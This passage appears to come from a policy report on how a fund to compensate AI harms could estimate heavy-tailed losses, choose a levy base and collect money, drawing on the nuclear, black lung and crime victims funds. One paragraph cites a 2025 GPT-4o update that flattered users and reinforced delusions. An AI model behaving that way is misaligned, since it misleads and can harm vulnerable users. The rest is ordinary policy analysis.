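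The cyber estimates need more caution. Maillart and Sornette measured losses in identities, not dollars, and a breach of 100 million records probably doesn't cost a hundred times as much as a breach of one million. The dollar figures avoid this problem but come from a small and possibly unusual share of incidents. In the larger database that Eling and colleagues used, only about 5 percent of incidents had a known financial loss. They tested for selection bias by studying what happened when US states made companies disclose breaches, and found no strong evidence of it. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German…* is more critical of public loss databases, including the kind that Eling and Wirfs used, because nobody can establish that they are complete or representative. They have especially little data on small firms and small losses. Missing small losses can make a tail look heavier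 than it is, and Wheatley and colleagues saw this effect in their data when they lowered the threshold below $20 million.

### How few events the estimates rest on

The Hill estimator, one of the standard methods, shows why a tail index is hard to estimate precisely. It takes the k largest losses, divides each by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. If a fund's five largest losses are $1,000 million, $300 million, $150 million, $80 million and $50 million, the estimate of α is 0.79. If the largest had instead been $100 million, the estimate would be 1.23, and the expected payout per accident in the earlier example with a $10 billion cap would fall from $168 million to $44 million.

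More data make the estimate of α more precise, but slowly, because its standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of k, the number of extreme losses used. A fund would need about 190 extreme losses to estimate an α of 0.7 to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Chen and Wang suggest using the largest 1 to 5 percent of a sample, so the full record would have to contain at least 3,800 losses. Wheatley and colleagues used only the five largest nuclear accidents and got an α of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.19.

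Some records don't show whether the mean loss is finite. An estimate from cyber damage data in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) corresponds to an α of about 1.04, with a 95 percent interval from 0.73 to 1.82. In the example with a $10 billion cap, that interval gives an expected payout between $22 million and $212 million per accident.

The Pareto formula may also be wrong for the largest losses. For a classic set of 40 windstorm losses, earlier researchers had estimated an α of 0.6 to 0.8 after formal tests failed to reject the Pareto model. Klar reexamined these losses and found an implied α of 0.79 for all 40, 1.26 for the largest 15 and 2.89 for the largest ten. A true Pareto tail would have given roughly the same α each time, so extrapolating from the full set would probably exaggerate the danger of an enormous storm.

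Nuclear accidents may deviate in the opposite direction. Wheatley and colleagues found borderline evidence that the three costliest accidents since 1980 were too large for the Pareto tail that fits the others, perhaps because an accident that gets out of control keeps growing. To cover total damage in 99 years out of 100, a fund would need $54 billion under their mildest assumptions, but $332 billion, about twice the cost of Fukushima, with a slightly higher accident rate and a heavier tail for the largest accidents.

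### Why pooling may not help

Insurers normally deal with uncertainty by pooling many risks. Suppose 10,000 firms use AI agents, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. If the failures are independent, there will be about 100 a year, and the fund's yearly payments will average $100 million and rarely exceed $130 million.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, which has a 1 percent chance per year of failing for everyone at once. The average bill is still $100 million a year, but the fund pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining year. Adding firms no longer makes the yearly total more predictable and only increases the loss in the bad year. If the firms were divided evenly among three independent models, a single failure would cost $3.3 billion, and failures would happen about three times as often.

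Real AI deployments are much closer to the three-model case than to full independence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, cites a figure from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independence of losses as one of six conditions for insurability and identifies reliance on a few models as the clearest new problem AI poses for insurers.

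Trout and colleagues point out that the danger is smaller because each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops responding, but it helps much less when the model keeps giving harmful answers that seem plausible, because nobody knows to switch. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Every product built on the updated model would have had the same fault that week.

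Pooling can fail even when losses are independent if their tails are heavy enough. Klar describes a proof that holding shares of several independent Pareto losses is worse than holding one whole loss if α is 1 or less. Suppose two companies each face a loss with α = 0.7 and split both losses evenly. Each company becomes about 23 percent more likely to pay more than any given very large amount, because it is now exposed to two possible disasters and half the loss from either could still be huge. At α = 1.5, the same split would make such a payment about 29 percent less likely.

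Capped losses have a finite mean and variance, so a cap restores the benefits of pooling in principle, but those benefits may come far too late. With α = 0.7 and a $10 billion cap, a fund would need about 2,000 independent accidents before its average cost per accident was typically within 10 percent of the true average.

### What is known about AI losses

Public data on AI harms mostly count incidents and include little information about their cost. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, made the most systematic attempt to use these counts. They wanted a measure like traffic deaths per mile driven, so they compared the growth of incidents with the growth of usage from 2023 to 2025.

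The incident index averages four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The company disclosures include banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed (the units of text that models read and write), and business spending on model access, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80 percent.

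The decline appeared in most of the checks. The 2025 ratio was between 11 and 31 percent of its starting value when any one series was removed. Of 45 versions that left out one or two series, 44 showed a clear fall. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, so it relied only on company disclosures, which had very little data for 2023.

Trout and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses:

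- The index has only three yearly data points.
- Journalists may stop reporting failures as they become routine, which would make AI look safer.
- A company that looks harder for abuse finds more of it, and its figures include harms it prevented.
- Lawsuits depend on what lawyers think they can win, as well as on how many people AI harms.
- Most of the usage measures track consumers, while businesses have reasons to hide their failures.

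A comparison within one company is less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 percent. Trout and colleagues think better detection may be hiding a larger improvement. That is possible, but the data would also fit a small improvement.

A fund's bill depends on the total number of harms, which can rise even if AI does become much safer per use, and the incident index nearly quadrupled in two years. The index also can't show how heavy the tail is, because public incident databases rarely record dollar losses. Lawsuit counts vary widely too. The litigation database behind the index contains 173 relevant lawsuits for 2023 to 2025, whereas Trout and colleagues elsewhere cite about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. Different definitions probably explain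 much of the gap, but a fund that relied on either count could badly misjudge its caseload.

Trout and colleagues also argue that the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false AI-generated claims that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were bringing wrongful death suits against AI companies. These cases show that AI can cause large losses, but they are weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier. When losses follow a Pareto tail with α = 1, ten times as many incidents typically produce a largest loss ten times as big, even if the tail stays the same. Maillart and Sornette noted a related effect in data breaches, where α = 0.7 makes the total number of stolen identities grow faster than the number of breaches.

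AI loss records also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues write that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months. Nuclear engineers have long raised a similar objection to accident statistics, since operators redesign reactors after each disaster, so the next accident happens at a somewhat different plant. Wheatley and colleagues answer that actuaries have often found stable patterns even when people learn from past accidents. That argument is weaker for AI, because companies replace models within months, while reactors run for decades.

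### Scenarios, expert estimates and tests

Without a usable loss record, a fund's designer can estimate what a particular disaster would cost. Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers of terrorism risk to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The insurers estimate the total loss and how much of it they, other insurers and the government would pay. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI.

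The method suits correlated losses because every insurer estimates its losses from the same event, and the Treasury can add up the estimates. It is also cheap, at $4 million to $7 million a year for the whole terrorism insurance program. But a scenario doesn't show how likely the disaster is. A $240 billion disaster adds $240 million a year to a fund's expected costs if its chance is one in 1,000, and $2.4 billion if its chance is one in 100. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster might also spread across countries and set off further disasters, unlike the fairly contained attacks in the present scenarios. Insurers would also report only what they expect to pay, so those that exclude AI from their policies could report very little even if the disaster hurt many people.

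Experts can supply the missing probability, but their record with rare disasters is mixed. In probabilistic safety analysis, nuclear engineers list the ways a plant could fail and assign each a probability and a cost. According to Wheatley and colleagues, almost all studies of actual accidents have found that this method greatly underestimates the risk. Its practitioners reply that the method is sound but that most analyses cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant. This defense is little help to a fund, which would have to pay victims whether a disaster began with a faulty valve or a tsunami.

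Trout and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from nuclear power. They report that by the 1970s insurers were pricing nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, and attribute this partly to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. The two accounts are compatible because insurers limit what they pay per accident, so they can price their share of the losses well without knowing how bad the worst accident could be. A fund with a low cap might be able to do the same.

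A fund would find it hard to tell good experts from bad ones. If experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 1,000 a year and they are right, there is a 98 percent chance that the next twenty years will pass without one. If the true chance is ten times as high, twenty quiet years are still 82 percent likely.

Performance tests measure AI systems directly. In the pricing method that Trout and colleagues propose, testers run a system through realistic tasks and count its failures. They also attack it deliberately (red teaming) to find out how badly it can fail. The results apply to the current version of a particular product, so they don't rely on outdated records, but testers have to repeat the work every few months.

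Such tests could be very useful for the heart attack claims described earlier. Suppose testers simulate 10,000 conversations about chest pain, and a chatbot wrongly advises the patient to stay at home in 20 of them. If the public has 500,000 such conversations a year, the fund can expect about 1,000 dangerous answers a year. It would still need evidence on how many patients followed the advice and how the delay affected them.

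Rare failures are much harder to measure this way. If a system passes all 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in 10 million conversations. Trout and colleagues say red teaming helps identify the upper limit of a loss, but it reveals only the worst failure the testers managed to cause. It also usually targets one agent at a time, although some of the largest losses could come from many agents interacting. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

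| What the fund needs to know | Disaster scenario | Expert estimate | Performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often ordinary harms occur | No | Roughly | Failure rate of the tested system, but not the resulting harm |
| How likely a catastrophe is | No | Yes, but almost impossible to check | No |
| What a catastrophe would cost | Yes, for the chosen event | Roughly | No |
| How many losses share a cause | Yes, for insured losses | Only if experts consider it | Only if tests cover many products together |

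A designer would probably need all of these methods. They could use tests to budget for common claims, such as those over dangerous medical advice. A scenario might show that the failure of a widely used model would cost the fund $50 billion. If experts put the chance of that failure somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year, its expected cost is between $50 million and $500 million a year. No test or scenario would narrow that range much, so the designer would have to set the levy knowing it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

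## Choosing who pays and what the levy is charged on

A forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten is less dangerous if the levy can bring in more money when claims rise. That depends largely on the levy's base, the quantity the fund charges for, such as tons of coal, doses of vaccine or dollars of revenue. Two American funds have run into trouble because of their bases. One taxes coal, and the US coal industry is shrinking. The other depends on criminal fines and gets most of its money from a few very large ones.

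### The coal tax

Miners who breathe coal dust for years can develop black lung disease, which scars the lungs and has no cure. A disabled miner's last employer normally owes the benefits. If that company no longer exists or doesn't pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays instead. Congress created the fund in 1977 to move the cost from taxpayers to the coal industry. According to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026), a miner without dependents receives $9,523 in 2026, plus treatment for the disease.

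The fund's main income is a tax on coal mined and sold in the United States. *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023) gives the rates as $1.10 a ton for coal from underground mines and $0.55 a ton for coal from surface mines, up to a ceiling of 4.4 percent of the price. Congress set these rates in 1986, and inflation has since removed about two-thirds of their value. Until 2022, the law also provided for periodic cuts in the rates. The ceiling limits how much money raising the rates now would bring in. If surface coal sells for $15 a ton, the tax can't exceed 66 cents a ton, whatever per-ton rate Congress sets. Exported coal is exempt from the tax, although mining it exposes workers to the same dust.

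The tax raises money from current coal sales, but most current claims come from mining done long ago. When power companies buy less coal, the fund's income falls at once, but it still owes benefits to sick miners for the rest of their lives, and often to their widows for the rest of theirs.

The same decline also adds claims to the fund. A mining company may insure itself against black lung claims if the Department of Labor approves and the company posts security, such as a bond. If the company goes bankrupt and the security is too small to cover its miners' claims, the fund takes them over. The fund is meant to be the payer of last resort, but in fiscal 2025 it paid 8,939 beneficiaries, while mining companies paid 6,767.

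GAO counts about 22,500 beneficiaries in fiscal 2025, including dependents, down from nearly 57,000 in 2004, so a surge in claims doesn't explain the fund's trouble. The number may not keep falling, though, because the most severe form of the disease has become more common in recent years.

### Whether old debt now outweighs benefits

The fund has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979. In 2008 Congress forgave $6.4 billion of its debt and refinanced the remaining $6.5 billion with bonds, which the fund was supposed to repay out of future surpluses. The tax never raised enough, and the fund now borrows each year to repay what it borrowed the year before.

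The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* gives the costs below. It reports receipts only as the share of costs they cover, so the last row is calculated from those shares.

| $ million | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 132 | 115 | 115 |
| Administration | 94 | 90 | 90 |
| Interest | 261 | 280 | 291 |
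| Receipts, mainly coal tax | about 250 | about 210 | about 140 |

Old debt costs the fund more than current benefits do. In fiscal 2026, interest alone costs 2.4 times as much as benefits. In fiscal 2027 the fund also has to repay about $3.8 billion of short-term loans and $126 million of bonds, and it expects to borrow $4.2 billion.

Forgiving the debt again would help, but perhaps not for long. Without interest, the coal tax would barely cover benefits and administration in fiscal 2026. In fiscal 2027 it would fall about $65 million short, and other income, such as repayments from mining companies, would fill only part of that gap. To cover benefits and administration by itself, the tax would have to raise almost 50 percent more than the department expects. To cover interest as well, it would have to raise about 3.5 times as much, while the industry is selling less coal.

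### The Crime Victims Fund

Congress created the Crime Victims Fund in 1984 and financed it with federal criminal fines. Most of its money reaches victims through the states. The Office for Victims of Crime's *2026 Crime Victims Fund Compensation and Assistance Allocations* says that each state compensation program receives a grant equal to 75 percent of what it awarded in an earlier year. Larger grants go to organizations that run shelters, crisis hotlines and similar services. In 2024 those services received $779 million and the compensation programs $176 million, according to NOVA's *Crime Victims Fund-amentals* (2024), a presentation by a victims' advocacy group.

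Paying for a fund with criminal fines is attractive because neither taxpayers nor law-abiding companies bear the cost. But the amount that federal courts collect in fines is unrelated to the number of crime victims and depends on very few cases. Derene (2005), in *Crime Victims Fund Report*, found that 12 corporate defendants supplied 45 percent of all deposits from fiscal 1996 to 2004, although courts ordered more than 50,000 defendants to pay fines in that period. Five of the 12 fines came from only two investigations, into price-fixing of vitamins and of graphite electrodes for steelmaking. NOVA's figures for 1985 to 2023 are even more lopsided, with fines of $100 million or more supplying 66 percent of deposits.

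So income can be heavy-tailed too. The 12 fines on Derene's list ranged from $100 million to $500 million, and the Hill estimator gives a tail index of about 1.7, with a standard error of 0.5. Twelve fines are far too few for a reliable estimate, but if the index is below 2, an average over a few years is a poor predictor of future income.

Since 2000, Congress has limited the fund's yearly spending to protect victim services from these swings. For years it kept the limit well below deposits, so the balance grew from $1.8 billion in 2007 to $12.1 billion in 2015. Then it roughly tripled the limit and began using the fund for other Justice Department programs. The figures below come from the Office for Victims of Crime's *FY 2007–2026 Crime Victims Fund Annual Receipts* (2026) and *FY 2007–2026 Crime Victims Fund End of Year Balance*.

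| Fiscal year | Deposits ($ million) | Spending cap ($ million) | Closing balance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6,584 | 2,573 | 13,082 |
| 2018 | 445 | 4,436 | 9,171 |
| 2019 | 495 | 3,353 | 6,448 |
| 2020 | 503 | 2,641 | 4,422 |
| 2021 | 774 | 2,015 | 3,193 |
| 2022 | 822 | 2,600 | 1,499 |
| 2023 | 1,386 | 1,900 | 1,019 |
| 2024 | 2,538 | 1,353 | 2,232 |
| 2025 | 3,157 | 1,900 | 3,545 |

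Deposits fell by 93 percent in a single year. From 2018 to 2023 the fund took in $4.4 billion, while Congress let it spend $16.9 billion. In one sense the reserve worked, because it paid for six years of services that the fines collected in those years could not have supported. But Congress kept allowing spending as if the large fines would return, and the reserve was nearly gone before they did.

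*The Crime Victims Fund (CVF)* (Sacco, 2024) reports that, starting in fiscal 2017, Congress based the cap on average deposits over the latest three years. One huge year can dominate such an average. Deposits averaged $2.5 billion a year for 2017 to 2019 but less than $500 million a year for 2018 to 2020, because the later average leaves out 2017.

Victim services bore much of the shortfall because they receive what remains after the fund pays for its other programs. *The Fluctuating Balance of the Crime Victims Fund* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that California's grant for these services fell from $396.6 million in fiscal 2018 to $87.1 million in fiscal 2024.

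### Attempts to repair the fund's income

In 2021 Congress began sending the fund the penalties that companies pay under agreements with prosecutors to drop or delay charges. These penalties used to go to the Treasury. By March 2026 they had brought in about $2.6 billion, or 29 percent of the fund's deposits since fiscal 2021.

The new money has been no steadier than the old. It came to $1.07 billion in fiscal 2025 and $81 million in the first half of fiscal 2026. Including fines, the fund received $350 million in that half-year, compared with about $2.5 billion in the same months a year earlier. About 60 percent of fiscal 2025's deposits arrived in a single month, November 2024. The spending cap for fiscal 2026 is $1.95 billion, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *OVC FY 2026 Victims of Crime Act (VOCA) Victim Assistance Formula Grant*.

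The fund may not keep everything it has received. The Office for Victims of Crime warns that some past deposits, including those from British American Tobacco and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, are open to review or legal dispute. The fund also doesn't receive the full amount of some penalties. Roll Call's *Senators seek answers on dwindling fund for crime victims* (2024) reports that the engineering company ABB agreed to pay more than $315 million in criminal penalties over a bribery scheme in South Africa. Only $83 million reached the fund, because prosecutors credited ABB for payments to foreign governments and another US agency.

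The Crime Victims Fund Stabilization Act (H.R. 909) would give the Crime Victims Fund money recovered under the False Claims Act, a law the government uses to sue people who defraud it. The fund would receive what is left after whistleblowers and the government have taken their shares, until the end of fiscal 2029. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to *House passes Schmidt-backed Crime Victim-Support Bill* (2026), from the office of Rep. Derek Schmidt. In July the bill had 32 cosponsors in the Senate, according to NOVA's *Crime Victims Fund Stabilization Act* (2026). On 11 September, NNEDV, a network of domestic violence groups, was still calling for a Senate vote in *Urge Senate Leadership to Pass the Crime Victims Fund Stabilization Act* (2026).

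The bill would probably raise the average deposit, but large fraud settlements are also irregular. A fund for AI harms that relied on fines against AI companies would have the same problem. It might collect billions after one scandal and almost nothing for the next five years, while ordinary claims arrived every month.

### Four tests for a levy base

The two funds suggest asking whether any levy base grows with the risk, would still raise money if the industry declined, can adjust without a new law, and covers those who cause the harm.

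A levy base grows with the risk if more of the dangerous activity brings in more money. The tax per vaccine dose does this well, since every dose adds a small risk and a small payment. Coal tonnage does it only for current mining. Criminal fines hardly do it at all, since a rise in assaults doesn't produce larger penalties for price-fixing.

A fund's ability to survive its industry's decline matters most when injuries take a long time to appear. If every black lung claim had arrived within a year of the mining that caused it, the fund's income and claims would have fallen together. No tax on current sales can by itself keep a fund solvent through such a decline, so a fund for a slow disease like black lung has to collect the full expected cost of each ton's claims when the coal is sold.

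Both funds have waited a long time for new laws. Derene recommended giving the Crime Victims Fund a share of False Claims Act money in 2005, and it took the House more than twenty years to pass a bill doing so. A law can avoid such delays by fixing a formula and letting an agency apply it every year:

**levy rate = (expected awards + administration + a share of any past shortfall) / levy base**

For example, suppose an AI fund expects $400 million of awards and $60 million of administrative costs, and wants to recover $40 million of an old shortfall. If the companies it covers have $100 billion of taxable revenue, the rate is 0.5 percent. If their revenue halves and costs stay the same, the rate rises to 1 percent. The formula works while an industry is large in relation to its claims. In a shrinking industry, fewer companies would have to pay for harm that others caused in the past, and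 the higher rate could drive some of them out of business.

A levy reaches those who cause the harm if dangerous companies can't easily avoid it. Mining companies have avoided the coal tax by going bankrupt, leaving surviving competitors to pay for the bankrupt companies' former employees. The Crime Victims Fund does little to match payers with harms. Its largest payers have included vitamin makers and banks, while its grantees serve victims of domestic violence more than any other group. This may be a good use of the money, but collecting it from those companies gives nobody a financial reason to prevent domestic violence.

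### Four possible bases for an AI levy

An AI levy could fall on the computing power used to train models (training compute), on revenue, on usage or on measured risk. Suppose a country wants to raise $100 million a year from three companies:

- A chatbot company has spent $3 billion on training compute. It earns $9 billion a year and handles 60 percent of all AI usage.
- An open-weight developer has spent $1 billion on training compute. It publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run a copy, and it earns nothing from them.
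- A medical app company runs the open-weight model. It has trained nothing, earns $1 billion a year and handles the other 40 percent of usage.

Suppose also that the medical app causes 60 percent of the harm, because bad medical advice is more dangerous than a bad poem.

| Levy base | Chatbot company | Open-weight developer | Medical app company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $75 million | $25 million | $0 |
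| Revenue | $90 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Usage | $60 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Measured risk | $40 million | Part of $60 million | Part of $60 million |

**Training compute** and measured risk are the only two of these bases that collect anything from the open-weight developer. Large training runs are rare, so there would be few companies to audit. But the charge doesn't reflect what happens after training. The developer of a model with a billion users pays the same as the developer of an equally large model that nobody uses, even though the popular one will probably injure far more people. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and each improvement would cut the levy without making the models any safer. A developer could also avoid the levy by training abroad.

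Electricity has similar problems as a base. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) discuss Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal for a fee on the electricity that large AI data centers use, and point out that some data centers generate their own power, which utilities don't monitor. An energy levy would keep raising money after a model is trained, because running the model also uses electricity. But the levy would be lower for a dangerous model than for a safe one that used more electricity.

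**Revenue** is easier to audit because companies already keep accounts. A levy set as a percentage of revenue also rises with prices and takes more from the companies most able to pay. But it misses free products, and a company that builds AI into a search engine or an office program may have no separate AI revenue to report. If the price of AI services halves and people use twice as many, revenue stays the same while the number of harmful answers could double.

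A levy on **usage** comes closest to the vaccine tax. Providers already record token counts to bill their customers. Wamhoff and colleagues warn that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different counts on different models. A fixed charge per token would therefore let companies influence their tax bills. Taxing the market value of tokens reduces this problem but requires someone to price free services.

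A usage levy might also collect more than the fund needs. A fixed charge per unit of usage would have raised five times as much money per incident in 2025 as in 2023, going by Trout and colleagues' indices. A surplus is easier to fix than a shortage, provided the law allows the rate to fall.

**Measured risk** is the fairest base in principle and gives companies the strongest reason to make their products safer. It is also the hardest to administer, because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to set a charge. Assessors would also have to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the company that deployed it, with millions of dollars at stake for both. Risk-priced fees for a state guarantee face similar difficulties.

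Testing can show that one medical chatbot gives dangerous advice ten times as often as another. A fund could charge the levy on a simple base, such as revenue, and adjust the rate for test results. For example, the standard rate could be 0.5 percent of revenue, with 0.25 percent for products that do well in tests and 1 percent for those that do badly. Companies would train their products to pass the tests, so testers would need to keep changing the questions.

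Revenue from domestic customers looks like the most workable base, with such an adjustment and a minimum charge for widely used free products. None of the four bases would raise much if the AI industry collapsed. This is less of a problem for AI than for coal if most injuries come to light quickly, as a stolen bank balance or a wiped database usually does. It would be a serious problem if some harms took years to appear, or if one disaster produced a wave of claims and ruined the companies that were supposed to pay them.

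### The August 2026 bill on taxing AI developers

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create an AI levy, but the money would pay for jobs. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to two committees.

The bill would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. According to the legislation tracker PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would owe whichever is larger:

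- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process, or
- 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and of certain transactions with related companies.

The rates would rise if unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, went above 5 percent. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

Because the revenue rate is higher, the token calculation would matter only for a company whose tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its taxable revenue. A company with $10 billion of revenue would normally owe $300 million. If it also gave away enough service to bring the value of its tokens to $20 billion, it would owe $400 million. This is a sensible way to cover free products, although the company and the tax authorities would probably disagree about what a free answer is worth.

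All the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says the agency would make grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools to create jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. Up to a fifth of the money could pay for job training. None of it would compensate people injured by AI systems.

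The bill's levy rate adjusts without a new law because it follows unemployment. That makes sense for a jobs program, but a compensation fund would need a rate that followed claims. Unemployment also rises in recessions that have nothing to do with AI, so the rate could go up just as AI companies were losing customers.

The bill's rates are high compared with what a compensation fund might need. If taxable AI revenue were $100 billion a year, a 3 percent rate would raise $3 billion. The $50 billion model failure in the earlier example has an expected cost of at most $500 million a year, which a 0.5 percent rate would cover on average. The fund would still need a way to pay the $50 billion if the failure happened in its first year.

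Other proposals also direct the money elsewhere. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden wants to use part of a new excise tax to help displaced workers, and that Warren would invest the proceeds of her tax in workers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. A public wealth fund would hold the shares and pay dividends to Americans. Shares would be a poor reserve for an AI compensation fund, because an AI disaster would probably reduce their value when victims needed the money.

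### Open-weight models and foreign developers

A levy on sales raises nothing from someone who gives a model away, and a developer that has published its weights can't count how often other people use them. Under the Casar bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. That rule suits a bill about jobs but would leave large gaps in what a compensation fund collects. A hospital that added an open-weight chatbot without cutting any staff would owe nothing, even if the chatbot gave patients dangerous advice.

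A compensation fund could charge any business that runs a model for customers, whether or not it developed the model. This charge would apply to the medical app company in the example above. The fund could also charge cloud companies that host open-weight models for others. Neither charge would apply to a fraudster who runs a model on a computer at home.

Legislators would have to decide whether the fund pays that fraudster's victims. If it does, companies that pay the levy cover harms from untaxed models, much as the surviving coal companies cover bankrupt ones. If it doesn't, victims have to prove which model the fraudster used, and most can't find out. Paying the victims seems better as long as such claims are a small share of the total. If they became a large share, the levy would raise the price of taxed models and push more customers toward untaxed ones, which would shrink the base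 further.

Foreign developers are easier to charge if the levy depends on where the customer is. A company that trained its model in another country would then owe the same percentage on sales to American customers as a domestic competitor. The domestic company could not reduce its levy on those sales by moving its headquarters or training abroad.

The levy is harder to collect from a foreign company that has no office or assets in the country. The Sanders bill might help, because it would require anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI services to tell the Internal Revenue Service, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). A compensation fund could go further and make large buyers pay the levy when a foreign seller did not. The fund still could not collect from consumers who use a free foreign app, so the government would have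 to block the app or accept the loss.

### Who bears the cost in the end

Companies will try to pass the levy on to their customers. At 0.5 percent, it would add at most 10 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. How much they can pass on depends on competition. If all AI companies pay the levy, prices will probably rise by most of it. If customers can easily switch to an untaxed open-weight model, companies will have to absorb more of the cost or lose business.

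Having customers pay can be acceptable, because people who benefit from a risky product then cover part of the harm it does to others, and the product's price comes closer to its full cost. The more serious objection to a flat levy is that it treats careful and careless companies alike. A company that spends $50 million to halve the injuries it causes still owes the same percentage of its revenue, and it may have to charge more than a competitor that spent nothing. Adjusting the levy for test results would offset some of the careful company's spending.

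Companies can build a regular levy into their prices in advance. This would be harder with a retrospective premium, which they owe only after a large loss, because many of the customers who benefited from the risk would already have left.

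## Collecting money before or after the loss

A fund can save levy money in a reserve before a large loss, or charge its members a retrospective premium afterward. California's electric utilities paid into a wildfire fund in advance, while oil importers pay most of their contributions to the international spill funds after a tanker accident. American reactor owners have promised to pay about $15 billion after a nuclear accident, and some writers on AI want frontier developers to make a similar promise.

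### What a reserve costs

Suppose five frontier developers want to be ready for a $10 billion disaster. Together they pay $500 million a year into a reserve that earns 4 percent, so it reaches $10 billion after fifteen years. If the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it has a 14 percent chance of happening before the reserve is full. After eight years, the reserve would hold only $4.6 billion.

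A full reserve is expensive to keep. If the developers could earn 12 percent by investing in their own businesses, holding $10 billion in 4 percent bonds costs them $800 million a year in lost profit. That is eight times the disaster's expected cost of $100 million a year, although part of the 12 percent return compensates investors for risk. Legislators are also tempted to spend a large balance, as happened with the Crime Victims Fund.

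Charging companies after a loss lets them keep the money until victims need it. It also makes the fund less dependent on forecasts, because members pay for the actual loss rather than an estimate made years earlier. But the fund can collect only what its members can afford when the bill arrives. Charging afterward also works poorly for injuries that develop slowly, because the companies that caused them may have closed before the fund bills them.

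Another advantage of a reserve is that the company that causes the disaster has already paid its share. Trout (2024) makes a related argument for compulsory insurance in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. The most successful AI developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks, so the threat of a bill after a disaster won't worry them much. An annual premium affects their budgets whatever they believe about the risks.

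### How the Price-Anderson system works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on what they could owe. The government promised to pay the next $500 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing that promise by requiring owners of large reactors to pay up to $5 million per reactor after a big accident. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so the charge could raise $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, this covered the full $560 million, and the government's promise lapsed for large reactors.

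The amounts are now much larger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, gives the figures for July 2025 in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After an accident, victims' claims go through three layers:

1. **Private insurance** pays the first $500 million. Owners must buy this cover for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.
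2. **Retrospective premiums** pay roughly the next $15 billion. The scheme has 95 reactors, one of them closed, and their owners owe equal shares of up to about $158 million per reactor. If that is too little, they owe up to 5 percent more, which brings the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion.
3. **Congress** then decides whether to provide more. It has committed itself to considering further relief, but the law doesn't say where the money would come from.

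Reactor owners don't have to pay their shares all at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the yearly limit at $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion for all 95. If an accident causes $10.5 billion of damage and insurers pay $500 million, the owners owe the remaining $10 billion. That is about $105 million per reactor, which takes five yearly instalments to collect. The limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but victims have to wait unless somebody lends the fund the difference.

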